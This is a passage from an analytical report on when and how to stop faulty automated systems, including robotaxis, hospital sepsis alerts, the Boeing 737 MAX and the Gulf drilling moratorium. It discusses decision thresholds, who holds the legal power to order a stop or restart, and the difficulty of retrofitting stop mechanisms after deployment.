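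0.05 ÷ 0.95 × 20 = 1.05, so p = 1.05 ÷ 2.05 = 0.51

The company should now stop every car gently, but the evidence is not quite strong enough to justify an abrupt stop. A gentle stop would have been justified even if the second incident had been only four times as likely with a shared defect as without one. A company with better ways of stopping its cars can therefore act on weaker evidence.

The threshold also depends on how long the stop lasts. If an abrupt stop lasts a week instead of a day, the threshold falls from 0.52 to 0.16, because the stop causes the same one-time harm but protects people for seven times as long. A gentle stop of one hour has a threshold of 1.1. Since a probability can't exceed 1, that stop does more harm than good even when the defect is certainly shared. However long the stop, the threshold never falls below b ÷ h, which is 0.10 in this example. If b is larger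 than h, the cars are safer than their replacement even with the defect, and the company should leave them running while it works on a fix. The Phoenix pickup was probably such a case, with p close to 1 and h tiny.

### Limits of the rule

The rule treats a stop as instantaneous, but in a gentle stop the cars first finish their trips. If that takes ten minutes on average and every car has the defect, the extra driving adds about 0.00002 injuries per car. An abrupt stop adds 0.0009 injuries per car compared with a gentle one. With these numbers, an abrupt stop makes sense only if the defect is more than 50 times as dangerous as assumed, as it might be if cars had stopped detecting pedestrians.

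Fleet size matters again when stopped cars get in each other's way or block ambulances. If s is 0.0001 for ten cars but 0.001 for a thousand in the same district, the larger stop needs a p of 0.52 instead of 0.14. A company can avoid much of this obstruction by calling the cars in a few at a time.

The hardest number to estimate is h, because the worst harms are rare and an absence of injuries so far may be luck. Someone who wants to keep the fleet running can also pick a low h, and the formula will make that choice look more precise than it is. Calculating the threshold for several values of h shows how much the answer depends on the estimate. If the answer changes with every plausible value, the company needs better evidence about the danger.

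Adding up injuries also leaves out who suffers them. A freeway service mostly benefits its passengers, while construction workers bear part of the risk without agreeing to it. The rule also gives the same weight to an injury caused by a robotaxi as to one caused by a human driver. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

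A company can usually stop some units without stopping them all. It can apply the rule separately to freeways and streets, or to one group of patients and the rest, and stop only where the result supports stopping.

### Waymo's freeway ban

KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that California's DMV justified its November 2026 ban by citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, which continued after the corrective actions that followed the 18 May incidents. Waymo responded to criticism by citing its crash figures, and a spokesperson added that the latest incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

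The crash figures are a strong argument against parking the whole fleet. If human drivers took over all of Waymo's miles, a fault shared across the fleet would have to raise Waymo's rate of injury crashes more than fivefold, from 0.67 to above 3.77 per million miles, before a long stop reduced injuries. For serious injuries, the increase would have to be nearly twentyfold.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets but not freeways, so its results are a weak argument against a freeway ban. The value of b on freeways is unknown. It may well be lower than on streets, because freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile, which leaves less room for improvement.

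The other quantities favour the ban. Three cars entered the same closure on one day, so p is close to 1. Cars that take another route don't have to halt in traffic, so s is close to zero. The lack of injuries in November is only weak evidence that h is small, because four incidents without an injury are statistically compatible with an injury risk of up to about 50% per incident. Workers were on foot in the closed lanes, so the DMV was right not to wait for a larger sample.

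Reimer objects that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so old miles may not describe today's cars. This is a fairly weak reason to doubt the fleet as a whole. About 100 million of the miles date from the first half of 2026, and the cumulative reduction in serious-injury crashes rose from 92% to 95% over that period, so the newer versions seem to have done at least as well. The objection is much stronger for one specific fault. The release that made cars drive past stopped school buses was in service for weeks, and a good average over all roads would have hidden the problem.

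Cars in other states had the same software problem, so Waymo's own nationwide pause fits the fault better than the DMV's order.

### An alert that fails for one group of patients

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital's sepsis alert normally catches 60% of cases, and a doctor suspects that it fails for patients on steroids, which can suppress fever. The alert misses the first five sepsis cases in this group. If it worked normally for them, the chance of five misses in a row would be 0.4 to the power of 5, or about 1%. If it missed 90% of their cases, the chance would be 59%. If p starts at 0.05, the five misses raise it to about 0.75.

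The result would be much weaker evidence if nobody had suspected steroids beforehand and an analyst had found the group by searching the data. Across 50 groups of five cases each, there is a 40% chance that at least one has five misses by luck. The starting p for a group found that way should be much lower.

If the fault is real, the hospital has to decide how many patients to take off the alert. Say it has 400 inpatients, 40 of them on steroids. Among the other 360, the alert prevents one late treatment per 1,000 patient-days. Among the 40 on steroids, low scores falsely reassure doctors and cause four late treatments per 1,000 patient-days.

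| Stop lasting ten days | Late treatments prevented | Late treatments caused |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 patients | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Only the 40 on steroids | 1.6 | 0 |

A hospital that looked only at the first row would leave the alert on for everyone, which would help the other patients but keep harming those on steroids. Stopping the alert only for the patients on steroids is better. Nurses can then screen those 40 by hand in a tenth of the time it would take to screen the whole hospital.

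This depends on software that can identify patients taking steroids and hide their scores. Without it, the hospital can keep the alert on and tell staff not to trust a low score in these patients, but a tired doctor may forget.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes less than five months apart. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Bishoftu on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

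After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a directive warning pilots about the flight-control system but let the planes fly. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) describes an internal analysis of 3 December 2018. In it, the agency estimated that there could be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, according to Aerospace America, but it still let the planes fly. The FAA's head later defended the decision by saying that the agency had thought the directive was enough, which in the terms of the rule means it believed the warning had made h small.

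The FAA grounded the planes three days after the second crash, later than the Chinese and European regulators. Its *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) cited wreckage and satellite tracking data that suggested "the possibility of a shared cause", but the agency had not established that cause. Both crashed planes were 737-8s, but the order also covered the 737-9 because the two models had nearly identical designs.

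A low threshold was appropriate here. Passengers could fly on other airliners, so the safety benefit lost was close to zero. Planes in the air could land as planned, and airlines could get permits to move empty ones, so the one-time harm was also close to zero. The main cost was money, which would raise b if the rule counted it. Even so, the 15 possible crashes in the FAA's own analysis already made a strong case for grounding the planes in December 2018. Even Boeing (2019) supported suspending all 371 planes in the global fleet, while declaring "full confidence" in their safety.

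### The Gulf drilling moratorium

A US court was much less willing to accept a blanket stop to oil drilling. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing eleven workers and starting a huge oil spill. On 28 May the Department of the Interior suspended drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, including at 33 wells that already had permits. Hornbeck Offshore Services and other companies that served the rigs sued.

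On 22 June, Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium in *Order and Reasons* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2010). He found that the government had treated every rig as an imminent danger "because one rig failed and although no one yet fully knows why", and asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" He also found that the government had ignored the other rigs' safety records and had not considered suspending individual rigs until they met new safety rules. Nor had it explained why the moratorium began at a depth of 500 feet when its own report mostly discussed 1,000 feet.

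Nine years later, the FAA thought a fault in one 737 MAX might well be present in the others, because they shared a design. The rigs had different owners, crews and safety records, but Feldman dismissed some evidence of a common weakness too quickly. In one study, the shear rams, the blades that cut the pipe to seal a well in an emergency, had failed on three of six rigs tested. That sample is small, but it is some evidence that other rigs had the same weakness.

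He also called it "disturbing" that the spill was tying up the department's resources, but that was a fair reason for a wider stop. A second blowout does more damage while the response crews are busy with the first, so h is temporarily higher. Similarly, a city whose fire engines are all at a wildfire could reasonably stop robotaxis on weaker evidence than usual.

Another weakness in the government's case was that eight experts it had consulted opposed the blanket moratorium. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, they thought it would not measurably reduce the risk and might do more lasting economic damage than the spill.

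The ruling had little practical effect. The department withdrew the moratorium and issued an equivalent one, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit declined to decide whether the injunction had been lawful. Perez cites estimates that deepwater permits fell by about 71% and the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs, though the moratorium's effects are hard to separate from those of the spill.

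Feldman accepted that a wide stop could be justified despite the economic harm if it was based on a rational reading of the evidence. Stopping one company's cars that share the same faulty software would resemble the 737 MAX grounding, while stopping every company's robotaxis after one company's failure would be closer to the drilling moratorium. The DMV's freeway ban applied to one company and one type of road, and followed repeated incidents and a failed fix. It would probably have satisfied most of Feldman's objections, although his ruling applied federal law and doesn't bind a state agency.

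## Who may order a stop and a restart

The people closest to a failing system can usually stop it for only one car or one patient, while companies and hospitals can stop it for far more. Regulators can overrule them, but only after meeting a legal test. The table covers the United States and uses California's rules for driverless cars.

| Who | What they may stop | On what evidence | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
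| Passenger | Their own ride | None needed | When the car finds a place to pull over |
| Patient | Their own treatment | None needed | At once, if a replacement is ready |
| Clinician | Automated treatment or alerts for one patient | Clinical judgement | Usually at once |
| Remote driver | The connected car | Camera views | Seconds |
| Police officer or firefighter | One car, or driverless traffic in an emergency area | What they see at the scene | 30 seconds to reach the company, two minutes for it to send an area order |
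| Robotaxi company | Any or all of its cars | Its own judgement | Minutes |
| Hospital | A tool on its own wards | Its own judgement | Minutes to hours |
| California's DMV | All or part of a company's driverless service in the state | An imminent hazard, or a lesser reason with notice | At once, or after 30 days |
| NHTSA | Nothing directly; it can order a repair | A safety defect | Often months or years |
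| FDA | Distribution and use of a medical device | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | At once, with a hearing within ten days |
| Court | Whatever the case before it covers | Evidence that meets the legal test | Days to years |

### Getting the evidence to someone who can act

An officer who sees a robotaxi drive through a row of cones can deal with that car but has no general authority over the company's other cars. Since July 2026, the officer has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the new rules, requires the company to send the notice to the agency within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. The agency can then demand video and the car's software version, which helps it judge whether other cars have the same fault. After a traffic stop, however, the agency receives the notice through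 the company accused of the violation.

A California rule for oil refineries addresses the same problem, that people who see a danger may lack the power to stop it. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one, as Perez describes. A hospital could similarly let any nurse recommend turning off a clinical AI tool and require a named person on duty to decide.

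California's rules also cover what happens after an officer has stopped a car. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. Under the new rules, a remote driver must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop and keep it there with its automated functions off. According to the California DMV, the remote driver also may not move the car during a traffic stop unless an officer says so. If a car has a manual override, police and firefighters must be able to use it, but the rules don't require every car to have one. Without an override, an officer depends on remote staff and a working network.

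### California's partial restrictions

In 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The 2026 rules let it take smaller measures instead. It can reduce the number of cars, limit their speed, require a person on board, or restrict the service by area, road type, weather or time of day.

The agency normally has to give 30 days' written notice. Grounds for action include misleading information, unanswered questions and an unreasonable risk of injury. It can act immediately if a company has misrepresented safety information or if there is an imminent hazard. It used the imminent hazard exception to ban Waymo from freeways.

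An open federal recall of the automated driving system is another ground for immediate suspension, but only of the recalled vehicles. Waymo's November recall over closed freeway lanes covers its whole fleet, so the DMV could apparently suspend every driverless Waymo in California while that recall is open, but the DMV has restricted only freeway driving. Partial restrictions make it easier for a regulator to act early, because it doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and ending a service. But a regulator might settle for a partial restriction when the fault affects every road.

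A company has five days to request a hearing on an immediate order, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force meanwhile. If the order is a suspension, the company has to show why it shouldn't continue. The DMV's director or an employee the director appoints runs the hearing, so the agency reviews its own decision.

### What a federal recall can require

US law requires a carmaker that finds a safety defect to report it to NHTSA within five working days and to fix the cars free of charge. If the company denies the defect, NHTSA can investigate, hear the company's case and order a recall, which the company can fight in court. This process can be slow, as the investigation that led to Tesla's Autosteer recall took two years, and Tesla agreed to that recall without an order.

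A recall order requires a notice to owners and a remedy. NHTSA has no general power to order cars off the road while the remedy is pending. Waymo was restricting its own service when it kept its cars away from roads that might flood.

State law can give officials the power to order a stop. Texas law, which Perez cites, directs a state agency to suspend, revoke or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not in safe operational condition. In a state without such a law, officials may have to persuade the company or go to court.

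### Medical devices, and software outside the FDA's reach

Device makers carry out most recalls voluntarily. If the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, the agency must order the company to stop distributing the device and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The company can have a hearing within ten days. The FDA may then order a recall.

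Under US law, a recall order can't take a device away from individual patients, and it can't take one from a hospital if removing the device would be riskier than leaving it in use. The wearer of a faulty insulin pump would therefore receive a warning but keep the pump until a replacement was ready.

The FDA can use these powers only on software that legally counts as a medical device. Since 2016, US law has excluded decision support that meets all of these conditions:

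- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or a heart trace.
- It works by displaying or analysing medical information about a patient or from sources such as guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA probably has no authority over a program that suggests three drugs and shows the guideline behind each. It has none over billing and scheduling software, and usually none over tools that only draft visit notes. It does have authority over software that detects bleeding on CT scans and algorithms that dose insulin. Sepsis alerts are harder to classify because a nurse may see a score without being able to check how the model reached it.

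The FDA can bring excluded decision support back under its control, but it first has to find that the software is reasonably likely to cause serious harm and then issue a final order. That takes too long for an emergency. Until the order is issued, the hospital and the vendor may be the only ones able to stop the software quickly.

### The EU AI Act's "stop" button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The provider, usually the company that developed the system, has to build this in, and the deployer, such as a hospital, has to assign the person who oversees it. Perez points out that the Act doesn't specify who may order that person to press the button or what evidence would justify it.

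Other articles impose duties to act:

- A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.
- A deployer must suspend its own use if it has reason to think that the system may pose a risk even when used as instructed. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority.
- A national authority can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system that breaks the rules, within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict or recall the system itself.

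A recall under the Act can include disabling a system already in use. But no public authority has the power to operate the Article 14 stop, so an authority has to order a company to act. Companies have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if somebody has died. Those deadlines suit an investigation but are too long for an emergency stop.

A hospital's duty as deployer depends on what it can find out. The provider writes the instructions and knows the system best, and the hospital usually can't inspect the model. A hospital that compares the model's predictions with its patients' outcomes is much more likely to notice when it should stop using the model.

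Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply directly to robotaxis, because the Act exempts vehicles under type approval (the EU's system for approving vehicle models before sale) from most of its requirements. The Commission must instead take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. For now, a robotaxi's stop requirements come from vehicle law, including the rules on remote intervention.

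The Act does cover AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, but as of December 2026 its duties for the makers of these devices, including Article 14, have not started. The original start date was 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025 it also proposed giving medical devices the same exemption as vehicles. Medical device law would then determine whether a device needs a stop button.

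### How often harmful AI is stopped

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms, to find out how often people stop AI systems. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately classified 1,400 incidents by what stopped the system and what could have stopped it. Perez removed 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

He found no stop in 972 of the 1,213 cases, or about 80%. Of the other 241, the company withdrew the system in 76, a government agency ordered the stop in 58, a court ordered it in 41, a platform or cloud provider cut the system off in 34, and an automatic technical stop worked in 32.

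In 340 of the 972 incidents where no stop occurred, someone could have used an existing stop mechanism. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something needed for it was missing.

| Type of harm | Legal authority was missing | Technology was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| Economic, societal or informational | 493 | 75 |

Vehicles account for 15 of the 51 physical harms with missing technology, and chatbots for another 18, mostly cases of self-harm or harmful medical advice. Perez gives no separate figure for hospital software or medical devices, so we can learn little from his study about the clinical systems that most need a careful stop.

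"Missing technology" can mean inadequate sensing as well as a missing off switch. In one of his examples, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry trailer in 2016, killing its driver. The car's cameras had not distinguished the trailer from the bright sky. The driver could have braked, but the car needed better hazard detection to stop itself. For vehicles, the finding therefore supports better sensing as much as better stop commands.

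The 80% figure also doesn't measure how often stop mechanisms fail. A stop that prevents harm seldom makes the news, so it seldom enters the database. Many harms are over in seconds, and Perez doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm is complete as a stop. This rule is hard to apply consistently. He doesn't count a shopping centre's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one running into a child, but he does count Uber's decision to suspend testing after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian.

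The classification is uncertain. The two models' labels matched in 80% of incidents for what had stopped the system, but in only 60% for whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases where the labels matched and changed five. He also used a rule that classified harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which raises the legal total. He did not register the split by type of harm as a hypothesis in advance. Still, the difference between physical and other harms is so large that classification errors probably don't explain all of it.

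### Binding stop rules in AI law

Perez also examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in seven: the EU AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. The California law is a marginal case, since it makes companies revoke licences for generative AI that can no longer label its output.

Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or health, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that any agency would be ready in an emergency, because so many are entitled to act. Vietnam's law took effect in March 2026 but gives existing healthcare systems 18 months to comply. During that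 time, the authorities can still suspend a system if they find that it poses a risk of serious harm.

Perez's figure of seven out of forty understates the law on robotaxis. He excluded laws that regulate an existing activity into which AI has been introduced, such as vehicle codes, so the figure omits California's and Texas's powers over driverless cars. It is more informative about hospital software that no device law covers.

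### Deciding on a restart

A reasonable suspicion of danger can justify a stop, but a restart needs evidence that the danger has gone or become acceptably small. Perez found no AI instrument that specifies who may authorise a return to service or what evidence that person needs.

Aviation has a clear procedure. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX without setting an end date. It lifted the order 20 months later, in November 2020, only after Boeing had changed the software and the agency had reviewed the design and required new pilot training. Each aircraft also had to receive specified corrections before it could fly again.

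California's rules are less specific. To end a restriction, a company submits data on how it has corrected the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once the agency is satisfied. The rules set no threshold for this decision, and the DMV acknowledges that no single safety standard exists for automated driving. The agency can therefore ask for evidence suited to each problem, but a company can't know in advance how much evidence will be enough.

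A pass mark for Waymo's freeway fault might look like this. Suppose the DMV wants 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 closed lanes. If failures are independent, the cars have to meet about 3,000 closures without entering any:

closures needed with no failures ≈ 3 ÷ highest acceptable failure rate = 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000

If the cars enter one closure during the test, the number of closures they must meet rises from 3,000 to about 4,700. A hundred test cars that each meet two closures a day would need 15 days to reach 3,000 and 24 to reach 4,700. Waymo can collect this evidence during the ban because it may still test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. It should record a failure each time the specialist has to keep the car out of a closed lane. The closures also have to differ in layout, lighting and traffic, because passing the same one 3,000 times would prove very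 little.

Whoever orders a stop often also decides on the restart. Waymo itself ended its first freeway pause, and its cars later entered closed lanes again. The California DMV now decides when Waymo may return to the state's freeways, but Waymo can end its current pause in Phoenix, Miami and Austin without the DMV's approval. Apollo Go resumed service in Wuhan before Baidu had published the cause of the outage.

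Companies and regulators both have incentives that could bias their decisions about a restart. The company knows its software best but loses revenue every day the service is off. A regulator risks public blame if a restart goes wrong and usually much less if a stop lasts too long. An outside expert could help by checking the evidence. California's rules mention such experts for reviewing the safety case in a permit application, but not for lifting a restriction.

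If nobody has set conditions for a restart, the type of order determines when the stop ends. An emergency geofence expires at its stated time unless an official extends it. That suits a fire, which is temporary, but not a software fault, which lasts until someone fixes it. A DMV restriction stays until the agency lifts it, which is safer for a fault but could keep a repaired service off the road if the agency is slow. A hospital's sepsis alert can likewise stay off if nobody is responsible for testing it again.

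Perez proposes that emergency orders expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that they are necessary. Each order would also state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the system meets them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order some AI systems shut down, but it includes neither a time limit nor conditions for a restart.

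If stop orders expired automatically, a faulty robotaxi could return to the road because an official missed a deadline. A fixed review date would be safer for software faults. The stop would continue until that date, when the agency would have to end it or explain in writing what proof was still missing. A hospital could do the same by adding one line to the notice that turns a tool off, giving the review date, the test the tool must pass and the name of the person who will decide.

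## Why a stop of the right scope is hard to add after deployment

How hard it is to retrofit a stop, or add it to systems already in use, depends on which part of the stop is missing. In April 2026, Waymo took only a day to restrict its whole fleet from roads that might flood, because the change needed only new settings and maps. Adding a second steering motor to a car that has one requires new hardware.

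The argument that such retrofits are hard starts from five things that a stop of the right scope needs:

1. records of the attribute that separates the systems to stop from those to leave running
2. a command path that still works when the system it has to stop has failed
3. a safe state that the hardware can reach
4. people who can take over the work
5. contracts and approvals that permit the change

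A stop needs all five, so if a company can add four of them in a month but needs three years for the fifth, the retrofit takes three years. The argument also depends on each being hard to add after deployment, which is true of hardware but much less true of records and driving restrictions.

### Records of whom or what to stop

In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw two AI models from all their users because it had no record of which users were foreign nationals. It had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Amazon then told US officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside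 the United States, including its own foreign employees.

Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), so the command path worked for the entire customer base in under five hours. Anthropic could also select by model, and its other models stayed available. But it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. A billing address shows roughly where a customer lives, but it doesn't distinguish a French engineer in Texas from an American colleague.

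Anthropic restored Mythos to a set of US organisations on 26 June, with the government's approval. It brought Fable back for everyone on 1 July, after the government had lifted the order. A company that can't identify the users it must exclude can therefore stop everyone and readmit those it can identify, although in this case the first readmissions took two weeks.

The case is limited evidence because the government may have wanted a complete withdrawal from the start, in which case a working nationality filter might not have satisfied it. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials phoned at 1 p.m. that Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

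A company can also add records later. On 8 June, four days before the order, Anthropic published a privacy policy that introduced biometric identity checks from 8 July, according to PPC Land. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the policy covers only consumer accounts, so it excludes business customers and developers. An identity check also establishes nationality only if the document shows it, and a driving licence usually doesn't. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

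Vehicle companies can face the same problem with parts. Suppose a supplier finds that one batch of brake sensors is faulty, and the robotaxi company never recorded which batch went into which car. Checking 4,500 cars at 20 minutes each takes 1,500 hours, or 30 hours for each of 50 mechanics. Until they finish, the company has to park every car or let some faulty ones drive.

Mechanics can still read serial numbers after deployment, but records of past events are harder to recover. A hospital can start storing the model version with every sepsis score today, but if nobody kept a log of earlier updates, it can't work out which of last month's patients got scores from the faulty version.

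### A command path that works after a failure

An over-the-air update can add a new stop command to a car, but the command will still depend on the modem and computer that receive it. Making it independent of them requires a second modem and antenna, and a second processor with its own power supply and wiring to the brakes.

A modern car already contains dozens of separate electronic controllers, as Bhattacharjee and Shi point out, so engineers could add a stop after deployment by putting an emergency program on the brake controller, without new hardware. This is a good solution if the controller has spare capacity, its supplier agrees to change the code, and the stop command can reach it without passing through the main computer. But engineers who never planned for such a program may well have routed every message through that computer.

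Medical devices need a local control for the same reason. If a pump can be stopped only from a touchscreen menu, that control is lost when the software freezes. A software update can't add a physical switch that cuts the motor's power. Someone wearing an insulin pump can still detach the tube to stop the insulin. Staff can disconnect a patient from a faulty ventilator, but someone then has to squeeze a bag by hand to keep the patient breathing.

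US railroads have twice had to retrofit equipment for stopping trains. Perez notes that Congress required interstate railroads in 1893 to fit continuous brakes, which let the engine driver slow the whole train. Full enforcement began only in 1900. After a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people in September 2008, Congress ordered railroads to install positive train control, which brakes a train automatically if the driver passes a stop signal or goes too fast. The system needed new computers and radios in locomotives, equipment beside the track, and a common standard so that one railroad's trains could run on another's lines. Installing it on nearly 58,000 miles of route took twelve years and more than $10 billion. The railroads finished in December 2020, five years after the original deadline.

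A robotaxi fleet should be much easier to retrofit, because one company owns the cars, builds them to a few designs and brings them back to its own depots. If a new brake controller takes six hours to fit, 4,500 cars need 27,000 hours of work, or about 42 days with 40 workshop bays open 16 hours a day. Designing and testing the controller would probably take longer than fitting it.

### A safe state within the hardware's reach

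If a car's only steering motor fails, the car can still brake, but no software can steer it onto the shoulder. A backup motor needs its own power and control wiring because one blown fuse could otherwise disable both motors. The same applies to a second braking system. Fitting either to a finished car means finding space for it, changing the wiring and repeating the crash and brake tests.

Software can instead restrict the car to places where its existing hardware is good enough. In the earlier example, a car that braked hard and steered straight on a motorway bend ended up 2.8 metres outside its path. At 25 miles an hour, with the same deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, it would stop in about eight metres and drift only about 60 centimetres, even on a much tighter bend with a radius of 50 metres. A company whose cars lack backup steering could therefore make them considerably safer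 by keeping them on slow streets. However, it would lose its freeway service, and a lower speed helps less if the brakes fail.

Medical devices often have no lower-risk setting comparable to a slow street for a vehicle. A software update could reduce the drain that Tandem's phone app caused on the pump's battery, but it could not add a second battery.

A safe state that engineers include from the start can make later changes possible. In August 2017 the FDA approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, to close a security hole that could have let someone nearby send commands to the device. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. During that time the pacemaker ran in a backup mode, at a fixed 67 beats a minute. Without this mode, the update would have been far more dangerous for patients whose hearts depend on the device.

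### People who can take over

When a hospital switches off an AI tool, its staff have to do the work themselves, and they may have become worse at it. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the centres then used the AI on some days and not on others.

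The team compared only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months before AI was introduced and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after the team adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who come to rely on the AI become less focused without it.

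The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because it compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors or patients to them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload could explain the lower detection rate. He also questions whether doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

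Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, still fewer than they had found without it in the first. That difference could be chance, but it could also be because the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time. Either would explain some of the fall in detection in examinations without AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skills only in the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a Norwegian trial published by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues in June 2026, found no overall decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more in 29.7% of examinations before AI,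 31.5% with it and 30.0% after its removal. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before and 27.2% after. The trial was too small to exclude a real decline in this group, since the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%.

The two studies also measured different situations. Pedersen and colleagues studied the period after the AI was permanently removed, and suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, which is closer to the first day of an emergency stop. If AI did cause their decline, regular days without it did not prevent it, so occasional shutdown drills may not keep a hospital's staff in practice either.

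People are still easier to add than steering motors, because a hospital can retrain its doctors and a robotaxi company can hire more remote staff, but this takes time. A new California law, SB 1246, requires robotaxi companies to provide stronger operator support, but only from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The law also allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes.

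A hospital needs to measure how well its staff perform without a tool before installing it. Otherwise, it can't tell later whether they have got worse.

### Contracts, approvals and old devices

A new stop function changes a product that a regulator has already approved. Bhattacharjee and Shi note that in some jurisdictions the authorities must approve critical vehicle updates in advance. According to the California DMV, a company that wants to change the operating limits of its driverless testing permit submits a modification application with test data. An insulin pump maker may need a new FDA review to add a manual mode, unless its change control plan already covers that change.

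Contracts can also delay adding a stop. If the vendor controls the stop and a hospital has signed a five-year contract without a right to pause the tool, the vendor can refuse to add that right until the contract ends. A hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs, because afterwards its staff depend on the tool and the vendor knows that leaving would be expensive.

Some devices cannot receive a change. In June 2019 Medtronic recalled older MiniMed insulin pumps because someone nearby could have sent them wireless commands to alter the dose. The company couldn't fix them with software, so it offered newer pumps. It had identified about 4,000 US patients who might still have been using the old ones. A hospital whose old monitors or ventilators have no network connection has to send a technician to change each machine, if the manufacturer still supports it.

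Approvals and contracts are rules, however, and people can change rules quickly. The export order that Anthropic received took effect at once, regardless of its contracts with customers. People also usually need less permission to stop using a product than to modify it. A hospital can tell staff to ignore a tool today, even if the vendor needs a year to build a setting that hides its results for one group of patients. The delay therefore mostly affects narrow stops, which need new functions.

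### What over-the-air updates can add

Waymo's fleet is the best evidence that companies can add a scoped stop after deployment. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The cars were already in service and needed no new parts to comply. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox once halted its service in one city after a collision and resumed it after an over-the-air fix (Bhattacharjee and Shi).

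California also expected companies to add emergency geofencing to fleets already on the road. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) became law on 27 September 2024 and gave them until 1 July 2026, about 21 months, to do so. By the same date, they had to staff an emergency phone line and equip each car with a two-way voice link for first responders. The voice link requires hardware, but robotaxis generally already have microphones and speakers for talking to passengers.

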